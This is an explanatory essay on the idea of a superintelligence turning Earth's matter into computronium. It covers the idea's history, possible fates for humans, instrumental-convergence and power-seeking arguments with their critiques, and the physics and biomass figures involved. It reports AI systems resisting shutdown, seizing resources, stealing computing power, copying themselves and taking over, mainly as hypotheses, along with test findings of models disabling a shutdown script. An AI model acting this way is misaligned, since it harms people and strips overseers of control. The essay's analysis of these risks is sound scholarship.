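# Uploading humanity into computronium: what a superintelligence's expansion would mean for biological humans and animals

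## What is computronium, and what does uploading humanity into it mean?

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to do as much computation as physics allows, or nearly so. Nobody has made any, and nobody knows for certain what it would consist of. The word comes up mainly in speculation about the far future of machine intelligence. Some writers fear, and a few hope, that a powerful enough AI would turn ordinary matter, such as rock, seawater, forests and bodies, into computing hardware.

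Uploading humanity into computronium is one version of that future. The AI copies people's brains in enough detail to run them as software, and those people then live, if living is the right word, in the computronium that replaced their planet. Copying people and converting the Earth are separate acts, and an AI could do either without the other.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, such as chip design, law, military strategy and negotiation. A chess engine does not qualify, because it beats everyone at only one thing. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking compared the gap between a superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and ants, and thought that whoever had such a system would probably hold a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world.

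That advantage leads to the idea of a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control over the world and no rival able to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives examples including a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or thwart. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach. A singleton can contain many people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal state does. A singleton matters for the fate of the Earth because it could decide what to do with the planet without having to bargain with anyone.

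A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, describes it as a system that is given the task of improving a paperclip factory's output and may be able to improve itself. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab, the AI eventually takes planets apart for material and sends self-reproducing probes to other stars to make more paperclips there. The AI could do all this without malice, because its goal doesn't include the usual limits that the factory manager had in mind.

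An upload is a person's or animal's brain copied in enough detail to run as software. A good upload of a retired bus driver would remember his old routes, recognize his daughter's voice and believe that it was him. Philosophers have long disputed whether that belief would be true. An upload could also surpass human intelligence. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent.

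The mailing-list post *Computronium* gives both a loose and a strict definition of the term. The loose one, from Eugene Leitl, covers any matter that supports computation, especially artificial substances that do it efficiently. The strict one, from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) in *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, covers only matter turned into a computer "of the maximum physically achievable efficiency". By that standard, even a computer made of moving molecular rods is probably too crude, since each of its parts uses hundreds or thousands of atoms. Yudkowsky's model case is a three-dimensional grid in which every atom has a role in the computation. Although the difference matters to engineers, it hardly matters to a planet's inhabitants, because an AI that covered the continents with excellent chips that fell short of the strict definition would displace them just as thoroughly.

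### Where the idea came from

Computronium began as an idea in computer architecture. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, at MIT, used the term "programmable matter" for a large array of tiny computing elements that communicate only with their nearest neighbours. By August of that year, the word "computronium" had appeared in a headline in the journal *Science*.

Later accounts often give programmable matter another meaning. Ball (2014), in *programmable matter kicks off*, credits Toffoli and Margolus with imagining small computing objects that sense their neighbours and rearrange themselves, which suggests a substance that changes shape on command. In his curriculum vitae, however, Toffoli (2021) names CAM-8, a multiprocessor that he and Margolus developed between 1987 and 1993, as the machine that embodied the concept. CAM-8 was made of conventional memory chips and logic circuits,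 and it moved data without rearranging its hardware.

The reasoning behind CAM-8 connects it to computronium. In nature, each small region of space acts directly only on the regions beside it. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, argued that only a computer laid out the same way can reach the greatest density of computation the laws of physics permit. The natural program for such a machine is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update repeatedly by a fixed rule, using local information. A prototype with eight modules and 64 megabytes of memory, about the hardware of a cheap workstation of the time, made some 3 billion cell updates a second on the simplest rules and roughly matched the supercomputers of the day at this one kind of work. On his home page, *Norm Margolus*, he recalls that DARPA, the American military's research agency, cancelled its parallel-processing projects before anyone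 had built the much larger machines that were the real goal. The prototype therefore showed the layout's advantage with ordinary chips but did not test it at the scale of single atoms.

Margolus did expect that step, or something like it. When a correspondent asked where the word "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) replied with a passage by Margolus. Margolus thought the most powerful computers of the distant future would be crystal-like arrays large enough to see, made of identical elements because these are easier to design, build and test.

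The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, brought living things into the discussion with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the book plots the growth of computing power and estimates the computing power of the biological brain. It also contains an often retold scene in which a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a computer one layer of brain at a time.

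Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, went further and imagined most of the inhabited universe rebuilt as a computer network, with uploaded people and artificial minds living in it side by side. (Moravec called the copying "downloading"; the usual term now is "uploading".) He estimated that a human brain holds under 10¹⁵ bits and allowed a thousand times as much for a simulated body and its surroundings, which makes 10¹⁸ bits for a person and 10²⁴ for a city of a million. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred of them stored one bit, there would be room for 10³⁰ such cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe. The essay does not derive the brain estimate, but even a millionfold error would not change the conclusion that converted matter could hold vastly more minds than the Earth does.

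Moravec did not think the uploaded humans would do well there. In his scenario, everyone earns memory and processing time by selling their work, and a human mind has to drag around a simulated body, like someone in a deep diving suit among dolphins. People would be tempted to drop the body, then the senses, then to replace their mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs, until what remained was no longer human in any sense. No one in this scenario kills anyone or takes anything by force. Moravec was cheerful about the prospect. Platt's *Superhumanism* reports his prediction that robots would match human intelligence by 2040, displace humans as the dominant form of life, and love them.

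Fiction, notably Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), introduced the word to a wider public. In the novel, posthuman minds take apart the inner planets to build computers around the Sun, while the remaining humans retreat towards the outer solar system.

By 2007 the mood was less optimistic. About 600 people met in San Francisco that September for the second Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human AI. Bailey (2007) opened his report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, by asking whether such an AI would keep people as pets, turn the entire Earth into computronium, "including the messy organic bits like us", or do something else. One alternative came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with computer intelligence so completely that they would become the superintelligences themselves. The computer scientist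 Stephen Omohundro warned that self-improving AIs would tend to acquire resources whatever else they wanted, an early form of the claim now known as instrumental convergence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the name "infrastructure profusion" for the danger that an AI will pursue some goal by turning most of the available resources into infrastructure, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions two examples. One is an AI trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, which gives it an obvious reason to want more computing power. The other is an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. It makes them, but because it can never be perfectly sure that there are ten, it keeps building equipment to check. This second example suggests that even a modest goal might lead to infrastructure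 profusion if the AI had no reason to stop.

### Five outcomes for people

Most of these stories focus on the machinery and are vague about what happens to the people. If an AI began converting the Earth or the matter around it into computronium, each person could meet one of five fates.

1. *The AI kills the person and keeps no record.* This is what the online essay *Prediction: any uncontrollable AI will turn earth into a giant computer* expects for all biological life, either because the AI clears it away on purpose or because the computers leave no room for it and give off too much heat.

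2. *The AI kills the person and stores a record of the brain without running it.* The result is a paused upload. It experiences nothing, and Moravec supposed that a thousand years on a passive storage medium might seem like no time at all to the mind that later woke from it. But nothing guarantees that anyone will ever wake it.

3. *The AI runs the person as an upload, with or without consent.* This covers a volunteer who goes on to a long and happy life in a simulated city. It also covers what Bostrom calls mind crime, for instance an AI that simulates people in order to study human psychology and deletes them when it has finished.

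4. *The AI keeps the person alive in a shelter or in an altered form.* Bailey's pets belong here. So does the halfway stage in Moravec's essay, a living brain that has lost most of its body and depends on life support, with electronic links to artificial bodies elsewhere.

5. *The AI leaves the person on a preserved Earth.* Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might stay almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security and doing little else. A more physical reason comes from a commenter on *Prediction*, who objected that a solid sphere is the worst possible shape for shedding heat and that an AI would do better to put its computers in orbit around the Sun. The essay's author replied that he had meant only the planet's surface, and that an orbiting structure might be best in the long run but the surface would probably go first.

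Different people could meet different fates, and a person's fate could later change. An AI might start running a stored record after a million years, or switch off a running upload and delete it. Death without a record is the exception because it permanently rules out the other four fates. Moravec did imagine later superminds recalling the human past so vividly that the people in it would live again. But he conceded that such a replay might be artistically enhanced or entirely made up, and an invented person would be a poor substitute for a scanned one.

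### Two routes to conversion

An AI could arrive at any of this by two quite different routes, and they call for different kinds of argument.

On one route, a misaligned AI takes the material for its own ends. *Prediction* argues that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with some worthless object would first make itself more intelligent. That would require computing power, so the AI might convert the Earth's surface into computing hardware long before it made a single object. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets out Bostrom's more careful case as a series of premises, including that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control, humans included, and that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. A reader can reject either premise, but both are claims about what an AI could do and what might motivate it, and the argument does not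 require anyone to think the result would be good.

On the other route, the AI carries out values that some people endorse and that favour conversion. Bostrom gives the best-known starting point in *Astronomical Waste*, where he argues that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means lives that never happen. He concluded, however, that utilitarians should put safety well ahead of speed. Others, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and, before 2001, Yudkowsky, have valued intelligence for its own sake. On that view, turning all matter into computronium to run a superintelligence might count as progress. Anyone defending such a plan has to show that the new minds are worth more than the forests, animals and people whose matter they would use, and that it is acceptable to do this to people who refuse.

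Endorsed values would not necessarily be good for uploads. Stafforini's *computronium*, a page of quotations, includes a passage in which Bostrom describes an AI that wants as much pleasure as possible and so makes hedonium, matter arranged to produce it. To save resources, the AI leaves out anything that isn't needed for pleasure, which may include memory, perception and language. Such an AI would have little use for a copy of the bus driver, because most of what makes him who he is isn't needed to produce pleasure.

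The same AI could belong to either route. An AI that produces hedonium is misaligned if its developers asked for happy people and aligned if they wanted hedonium, though the matter ends up arranged the same way in both cases. In another passage that Stafforini reproduces, Bostrom pictures the accessible universe turning into computronium and notes that this might look very simple from outside, like a sphere of technology spreading from the Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light. The kinds of lives inside the sphere, if any, would depend on how it started.

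## Why would a superintelligence want ever more computing power?

An AI built to settle hard mathematical problems has an obvious use for computronium, but it is less obvious why an AI that only wants to win chess games or make paperclips would need a planet's worth of computers. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would pursue the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates the idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot that places no value on its own life still has a reason to stay in working order, and similar reasoning gives agents a reason to seek resources, information and greater intelligence.

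### From a chess goal to stolen computers

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even AIs with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

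*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot that takes whichever action it expects to produce the most wins. More hardware lets it search for better moves, so it expects more hardware to bring more wins. Money helps too, because it buys chess books and tutors. Since the robot's goal attaches no penalty to theft, it has a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to do this quickly, because it can use early gains for longer and keep them from rivals. It will then rewrite its own program, since the effort is needed only once and the benefit lasts for the rest of its existence. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applies the same reasoning to almost any goal. He says the resources that matter are space, time, free energy and matter, and that an AI does not automatically care whom it hurts to get them.

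*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the case for acquiring resources to the claim that if having more of them helps you play better chess, you should try to get more. This leaves out the downsides of trying to get them, and much of the later criticism starts from that omission.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not determine goals, so getting smarter would not by itself make the robot lose interest in chess. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an appetite. People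 have good reasons to fill out a tax return but no drive to do it, and a superintelligence could similarly collect computers because they would help it achieve its goals.

### What the extra hardware would be for

A superintelligence would use some of the hardware for planning. Bostrom thinks an AI with a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value extra intelligence very highly, because it might gain enough of an advantage to decide what happens to the Earth and everything within reach of it. A superintelligence would also use some of the hardware for security, by running backup copies and defences. An AI that cannot rule out a rival superintelligence somewhere in the universe never quite knows when it has enough of either.

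An AI could use any remaining computing power to become more certain that it has met its goal. One example is an AI that keeps counting its ten paperclips, and Bostrom's paper has a similar example with 32. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, and one more inspection would raise its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The inspection is worth only 0.0000009, but if the AI gives up nothing by doing it and has no better use for its time, it will go ahead, and then look for more computing power to run the next one.

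Other goals are for computation itself. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, or simulate as many happy people as possible, gets more of what it wants from every processor it adds, and its goal is never complete.

These reasons would justify little expansion if expanding took a lot of resources. Bostrom expects it to take very few once an AI can build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The AI only has to build and launch one that works, and the copies do the rest. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could then use the rest of the cosmos to guard that planet and calculate better ways of running it. But Bostrom adds that an agent without such probes, or one whose equally powerful competitors have already taken the accessible territory, may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. The argument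 is strongest for a superintelligent singleton.

### A toy universe

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent gives each region's final state a score and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if all the region's possible states get the same score.

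The main theorem concerns a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may need some resources to start but returns them all and yields extra. Building solar panels is the paper's example. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from a region to which it is indifferent. If a cheap lunch in that region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than *u* elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A plan that leaves the region alone scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the region itself adds the same amount whatever happens to it, so the plan that harvests it scores higher. A further theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region will still take the resources if they are worth more to it than what it would lose there.

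Their "Bit Universe" makes this easy to check by hand. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which leaves a useless X and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

In a toy example, an agent can burn one bit to flip another, and there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, which reads 1011, and the agent doesn't care about it. The second reads 0000, and the agent gets a point for every 1 there. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two bits in the second region to flip the other two, and it scores 2. Its best plan is to burn all four of the people's bits and flip all four in the second region, which scores 4 and leaves the people's region as XXXX, where X marks a burned bit. Now suppose the agent gets two points for every 1 in the people's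 region. It leaves the three 1s there intact but flips the 0, so the region reads 1111, even if people wanted it to stay 1011.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. The theorems are still useful because they show which objections fail. Some critics say that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space holds far more energy than the Earth. The agent in the model can harvest both, so these critics have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Others say that the AI would trade with people, but the agent in the model trades only while that gets it more than force would.

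The agent in the model is also nearly omniscient, sits outside the universe it acts on, and has one fixed score to maximise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that real systems will have to rely on approximations, and that their model cannot show when a limited system would start to behave this way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also studied how common such behaviour is across possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and a finite number of actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

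They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The average runs over many reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

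The central proof works by swapping rewards. If a fork has two resting places on the right and one on the left, any reward function that makes left the best choice can be changed into one that makes right the best choice by exchanging the left-hand reward with one on the right. The larger side is therefore best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller side. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, shutdown is a single resting place with no way out, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

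*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises "at least half" to at least three-quarters in one small example. It adds that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

These results support a weaker conclusion about computing power than the title of the 2019 paper suggests. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, but in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers choose rewards for a purpose.

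In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises theorems of this kind, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. One gap is that an agent can keep its options open without trying to take control of its environment. Pac-Man, for example, keeps his options open just by staying away from the ghosts.

Turner himself has doubts about the theory. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aimed to extend it from optimal policies to learned ones. But that same year, he argued in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that training with rewards doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. The reward strengthens whatever habits of thought preceded it, and the system may end up caring about something else. If he is right, we can't infer much about what a trained network will do from a theorem about what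 most reward functions favour. The network might still learn to grab resources, but that would depend on its training.

Tests of language models offer weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would seek more resources. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of problems. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) reported that a model told to make money sometimes tried to copy itself. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, the models had learned from human writing that includes stories about power-hungry machines, and none of them was pursuing one goal over decades. Good behaviour in such tests would also prove little, since the argument concerns agents that could take resources easily and without consequences.

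### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that although more computing power may be useful to a superintelligence, Bostrom is too quick to conclude that the superintelligence will try to get it. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he is unlikely to pursue it because it isn't worth the time and the attempt would probably fail.

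A natural reply is that a superintelligence would face lower costs for everything. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already guessing what the AI wants. This seems too strong, because energy used on one project is unavailable for another whatever the agent wants, and better technology reduces that kind of cost for nearly any agent.

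Gallow then supposes that the AI's desires are random and asks which choices those desires would favour. Gallow finds that they would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the AI's present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the result gives Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

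The third bias may matter more than Gallow allows. If an AI's desires are random, each complete plan is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose that 1,000 possible plans begin with building computers and ten begin without them, and that each leads to a different outcome. The AI's favourite will begin with computers about 99% of the time, because there are more such plans. This argument depends on whether computers open up more outcomes than they close off, and an AI that paves over a rainforest has given up every future that contained the rainforest. Training also wouldn't pick desires at random, since an AI trained to deliver milk probably wants something to do with milk.

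*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic objection to Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The paper argues that neither of two existing accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Gallow also imagines an AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because that would delay the milk. Bostrom's AI has an equally modest goal of 32 paperclips, but it loses nothing by inspecting them again, so it keeps going. If each inspection carried a penalty of a millionth of the value of success, the check worth 0.0000009 would no longer be worthwhile and the AI would stop. A penalty on further action is what limits such an AI, and a modest goal doesn't supply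 one by itself. The AI's designers have to add it, and it has to cover every kind of expansion the AI might think of.

Another proposal is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. This idea, called satisficing, goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure that such an agent would be safe. It might build a second, more ambitious AI to do the job, because that plan would certainly be good enough.

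More thinking may also stop being useful. A commenter on *Prediction* pointed out that no amount of intelligence will beat a human chess master if the machine starts without a rook, and concluded that the AI would turn most of the Earth into a factory. The essay's author replied that some tasks, such as predicting the future, can always use more computing power. Both could be right about different goals. Omohundro expects a rational system to shift resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each, so the share that goes to computers would fall as thinking became less useful. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

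Impatience has a more limited effect. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. The agent keeps expanding, because it discounts the resources a later launch would use as well as those it would gain. For a probe launched in 100 million years, both would be worth almost nothing to the agent today.

Impatience does limit how long an AI will put off using what it has. According to *Prediction*, an AI's first phase of self-improvement could last millions or even billions of years, and the prize is so large that even a high discount rate would justify waiting for a while. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, about 7,000 years of waiting would cancel out even a 10³⁰-fold gain, which is roughly the ratio of atoms in the observable universe to atoms in the Earth. Such an AI would still want more computers, but it would put them to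 work on its goal quite soon.

A very long wait also requires the AI to keep the same goal throughout. Bostrom and Gallow both expect a rational agent to protect its goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this.

### Would a patient AI store its resources?

A perfectly patient AI might collect resources now and compute later. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this in 2017 as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through hot seasons. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that falls with the temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. By their estimate, a civilisation that saved its energy for the far future could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as one that used it now. On this view, the galaxy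 could contain enormous stores of fuel and hardly any running computers.

In a 2019 reply, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected that the argument assumes a computer can get rid of its waste entropy, or disorder, only by sending it into the cosmic background. The present universe is full of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and this matter can absorb one bit of waste for every bit erased. That rate will be the same when the sky is colder, so the AI gains nothing by waiting. The reply seems to remove the thermodynamic reason for delay, though an AI could still have other reasons to save its resources, such as not yet knowing what it wants to compute.

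A patient superintelligence would not necessarily be good for life on Earth, because it would have as much reason to gather and guard resources as one that spent them immediately, and stars waste a great deal of energy. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues in a pseudonymous essay that a long-lived superintelligence would remove hydrogen from the Sun to make it burn more slowly. The forum LessWrong judged the essay to be below its standard for new writers. By the essay's formula, halving a star's mass makes it about 11 times dimmer and lets it last nearly six times as long, but the formula is for stars of two to twenty solar masses, which excludes the Sun. The claim that nearly any long-lived superintelligence would remove the hydrogen is also much too confident. Still, the danger does not depend on the exact figures. An AI with the goal of keeping humanity going for as long as possible might dim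 the Sun to save fuel, which would freeze the biosphere.

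## What are living bodies and the Earth worth to it as raw material?

A computer needs matter to build it from, energy to run it and somewhere cold to send its heat. The Earth supplies all three, and so, in a small way, does everything alive on it. We can therefore roughly estimate the value of a forest or a person as raw material, and it turns out to be low. People and animals have more to fear from what an industrial expansion would do to the land, the temperature and the sunlight than from demand for their atoms.

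### The limits of computation

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum, called Landauer's bound, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. The bound exists because the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. If it leaves the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

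The Sun is the largest nearby power supply, with an output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting a star, could capture much of that. Dividing the Sun's whole output by Landauer's bound gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. Today's computers use roughly a million to a billion times that minimum energy. At a million times the bound, a swarm that captured all of the Sun's output could perform about 1.3 × 10⁴¹ operations a second, if each operation erases one bit.

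The figure of 10⁴² also cited for the same efficiency is too high for hardware at 300 K and would require running it at about 40 K. Cold objects radiate very little heat, so radiating the Sun's whole output at 40 K would take radiators with the area of a sphere about three times as wide as Neptune's orbit.

Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if only the laws of physics limited it. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all the mass of this "ultimate laptop" became usable energy, by E = mc², it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

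Nobody could use such a machine, because its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is also a theoretical limit, and it ignores the difficulty of getting data in and out. At 10¹² bits a second, reading a memory of just 10²³ bits would take thousands of years.

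Energy looks much scarcer than matter when the two limits are combined. If each operation used a million times the energy of Landauer's bound, 13 kilograms of Lloyd's ordinary matter would use up the Sun's entire output. An AI would still need a great deal of material for collectors, radiators and memory, but it would run out of power and cooling long before it ran out of atoms to compute with.

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, which lose none, such as flipping a 0 to a 1. A computer built this way would, in principle, use very little energy, so the amount of matter would become more important. Lloyd expects any real computer to give off some heat, though, because it has to correct its errors.

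### The weight of living things

*The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each group of living things contains. Carbon makes up about 15% of an animal's live weight and a larger share of a tree's, so these figures can be roughly converted to live weight. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms.

| | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Live weight (billion tonnes) | Share of the Earth's mass |
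|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.06 | 0.4 | 1 part in 15 trillion |
| All animals | 2 | 13 | 1 part in 460 billion |
| All life | 550 | 2,000 to 4,000 | about 1 part in 2 billion |

If the Earth were a person of 60 kilograms, all of humanity would weigh about four billionths of a gram, or as much as a few of that person's cells.

Lloyd calculated that the atoms in 50 kilograms of matter could store 5 × 10²⁶ bits. Moravec allowed 10¹⁸ bits for an uploaded person with a simulated body and surroundings, so a 50-kilogram human body could in theory provide the memory for 500 million uploaded people. But basalt could store about as much per kilogram, and it is far more abundant than living tissue.

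The AI might want carbon in particular. Living things are a fairly concentrated source of it, but coal, oil and gas are better. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, a study by the physicist Damon Binder of how fast an automated economy could expand its power supply, lists at least 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels, nearly 14 times as much as in all life.

### Burning the biosphere

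Living things also store energy. Someone arguing about indifferent AIs claimed that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. They were recalling an old calculation they hadn't checked for years, so it is worth redoing.

Burning the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. Most of that carbon is in land plants, so dividing by the Earth's land area, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, gives about 130 megajoules per square metre. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, or 17 megajoules a day. The stored energy therefore equals about 8 days of sunlight, and the claim is nearly right for land. Over the whole globe, oceans included, the biosphere holds only 39 megajoules per square metre, or about 2 days of sunlight. Measured against the sunlight arriving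 above the atmosphere, the figures are about 4.5 days for land and 1.3 for the globe. Dense forests hold much more energy per square metre than the average, and deserts much less.

How useful 2 × 10²² joules would be to the AI depends on when the AI gets it. It would last 35 years at the world's present rate of energy use, about 18 trillion watts, so it might tempt an AI that was just starting to build. But the Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in 32 hours, and the Sun emits it in about 50 millionths of a second, so it would add almost nothing to the supply of an AI with a working Dyson swarm. Human bodies would contribute only as much energy as about 13 seconds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

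Other fuels on Earth are almost as insignificant compared with the Sun. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day, and splitting all the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would add roughly another half-day's worth.

An AI might still burn the biosphere. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model would take it for any net gain, and burning dry wood clearly yields net energy.

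But the land under a forest could supply more electricity than burning the forest would. Binder's study includes a design for a very thin solar panel that would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, or 3.5 megajoules of electricity a day. A power station that turned 35% of the heat into electricity would get about 47 megajoules from burning all the living matter on an average square metre of land. A square metre of panel would generate that much in two weeks and continue for the rest of the year. An AI that wanted electricity would therefore have a much stronger reason to clear the land for panels than to harvest what grew there, and the animals living on it would lose their home either way.

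### How fast the machines could spread

How soon that would become a threat depends on how quickly the machines could build more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, assuming that robots and computers did all the work and that all output went into further growth. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in less than two years. Doubling would also take closer to two years than one if the economy replaced fossil fuels with electricity at today's costs.

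Those are top speeds, and reaching them would take time because few of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. His estimate is cautious in that it leaves out new inventions, which a superintelligence would presumably make.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar starting speed by a simpler method. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half their physical capital every year, which suggests that factories could double in two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI might cut that to about one year. The number of robots took six years to double most recently.

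Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It calls the work a rough research note, and this part is especially rough. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such animals prove fast doubling is physically possible, but calls the comparison weak evidence on its own about machines, which, unlike fruit flies, need chip factories to multiply.

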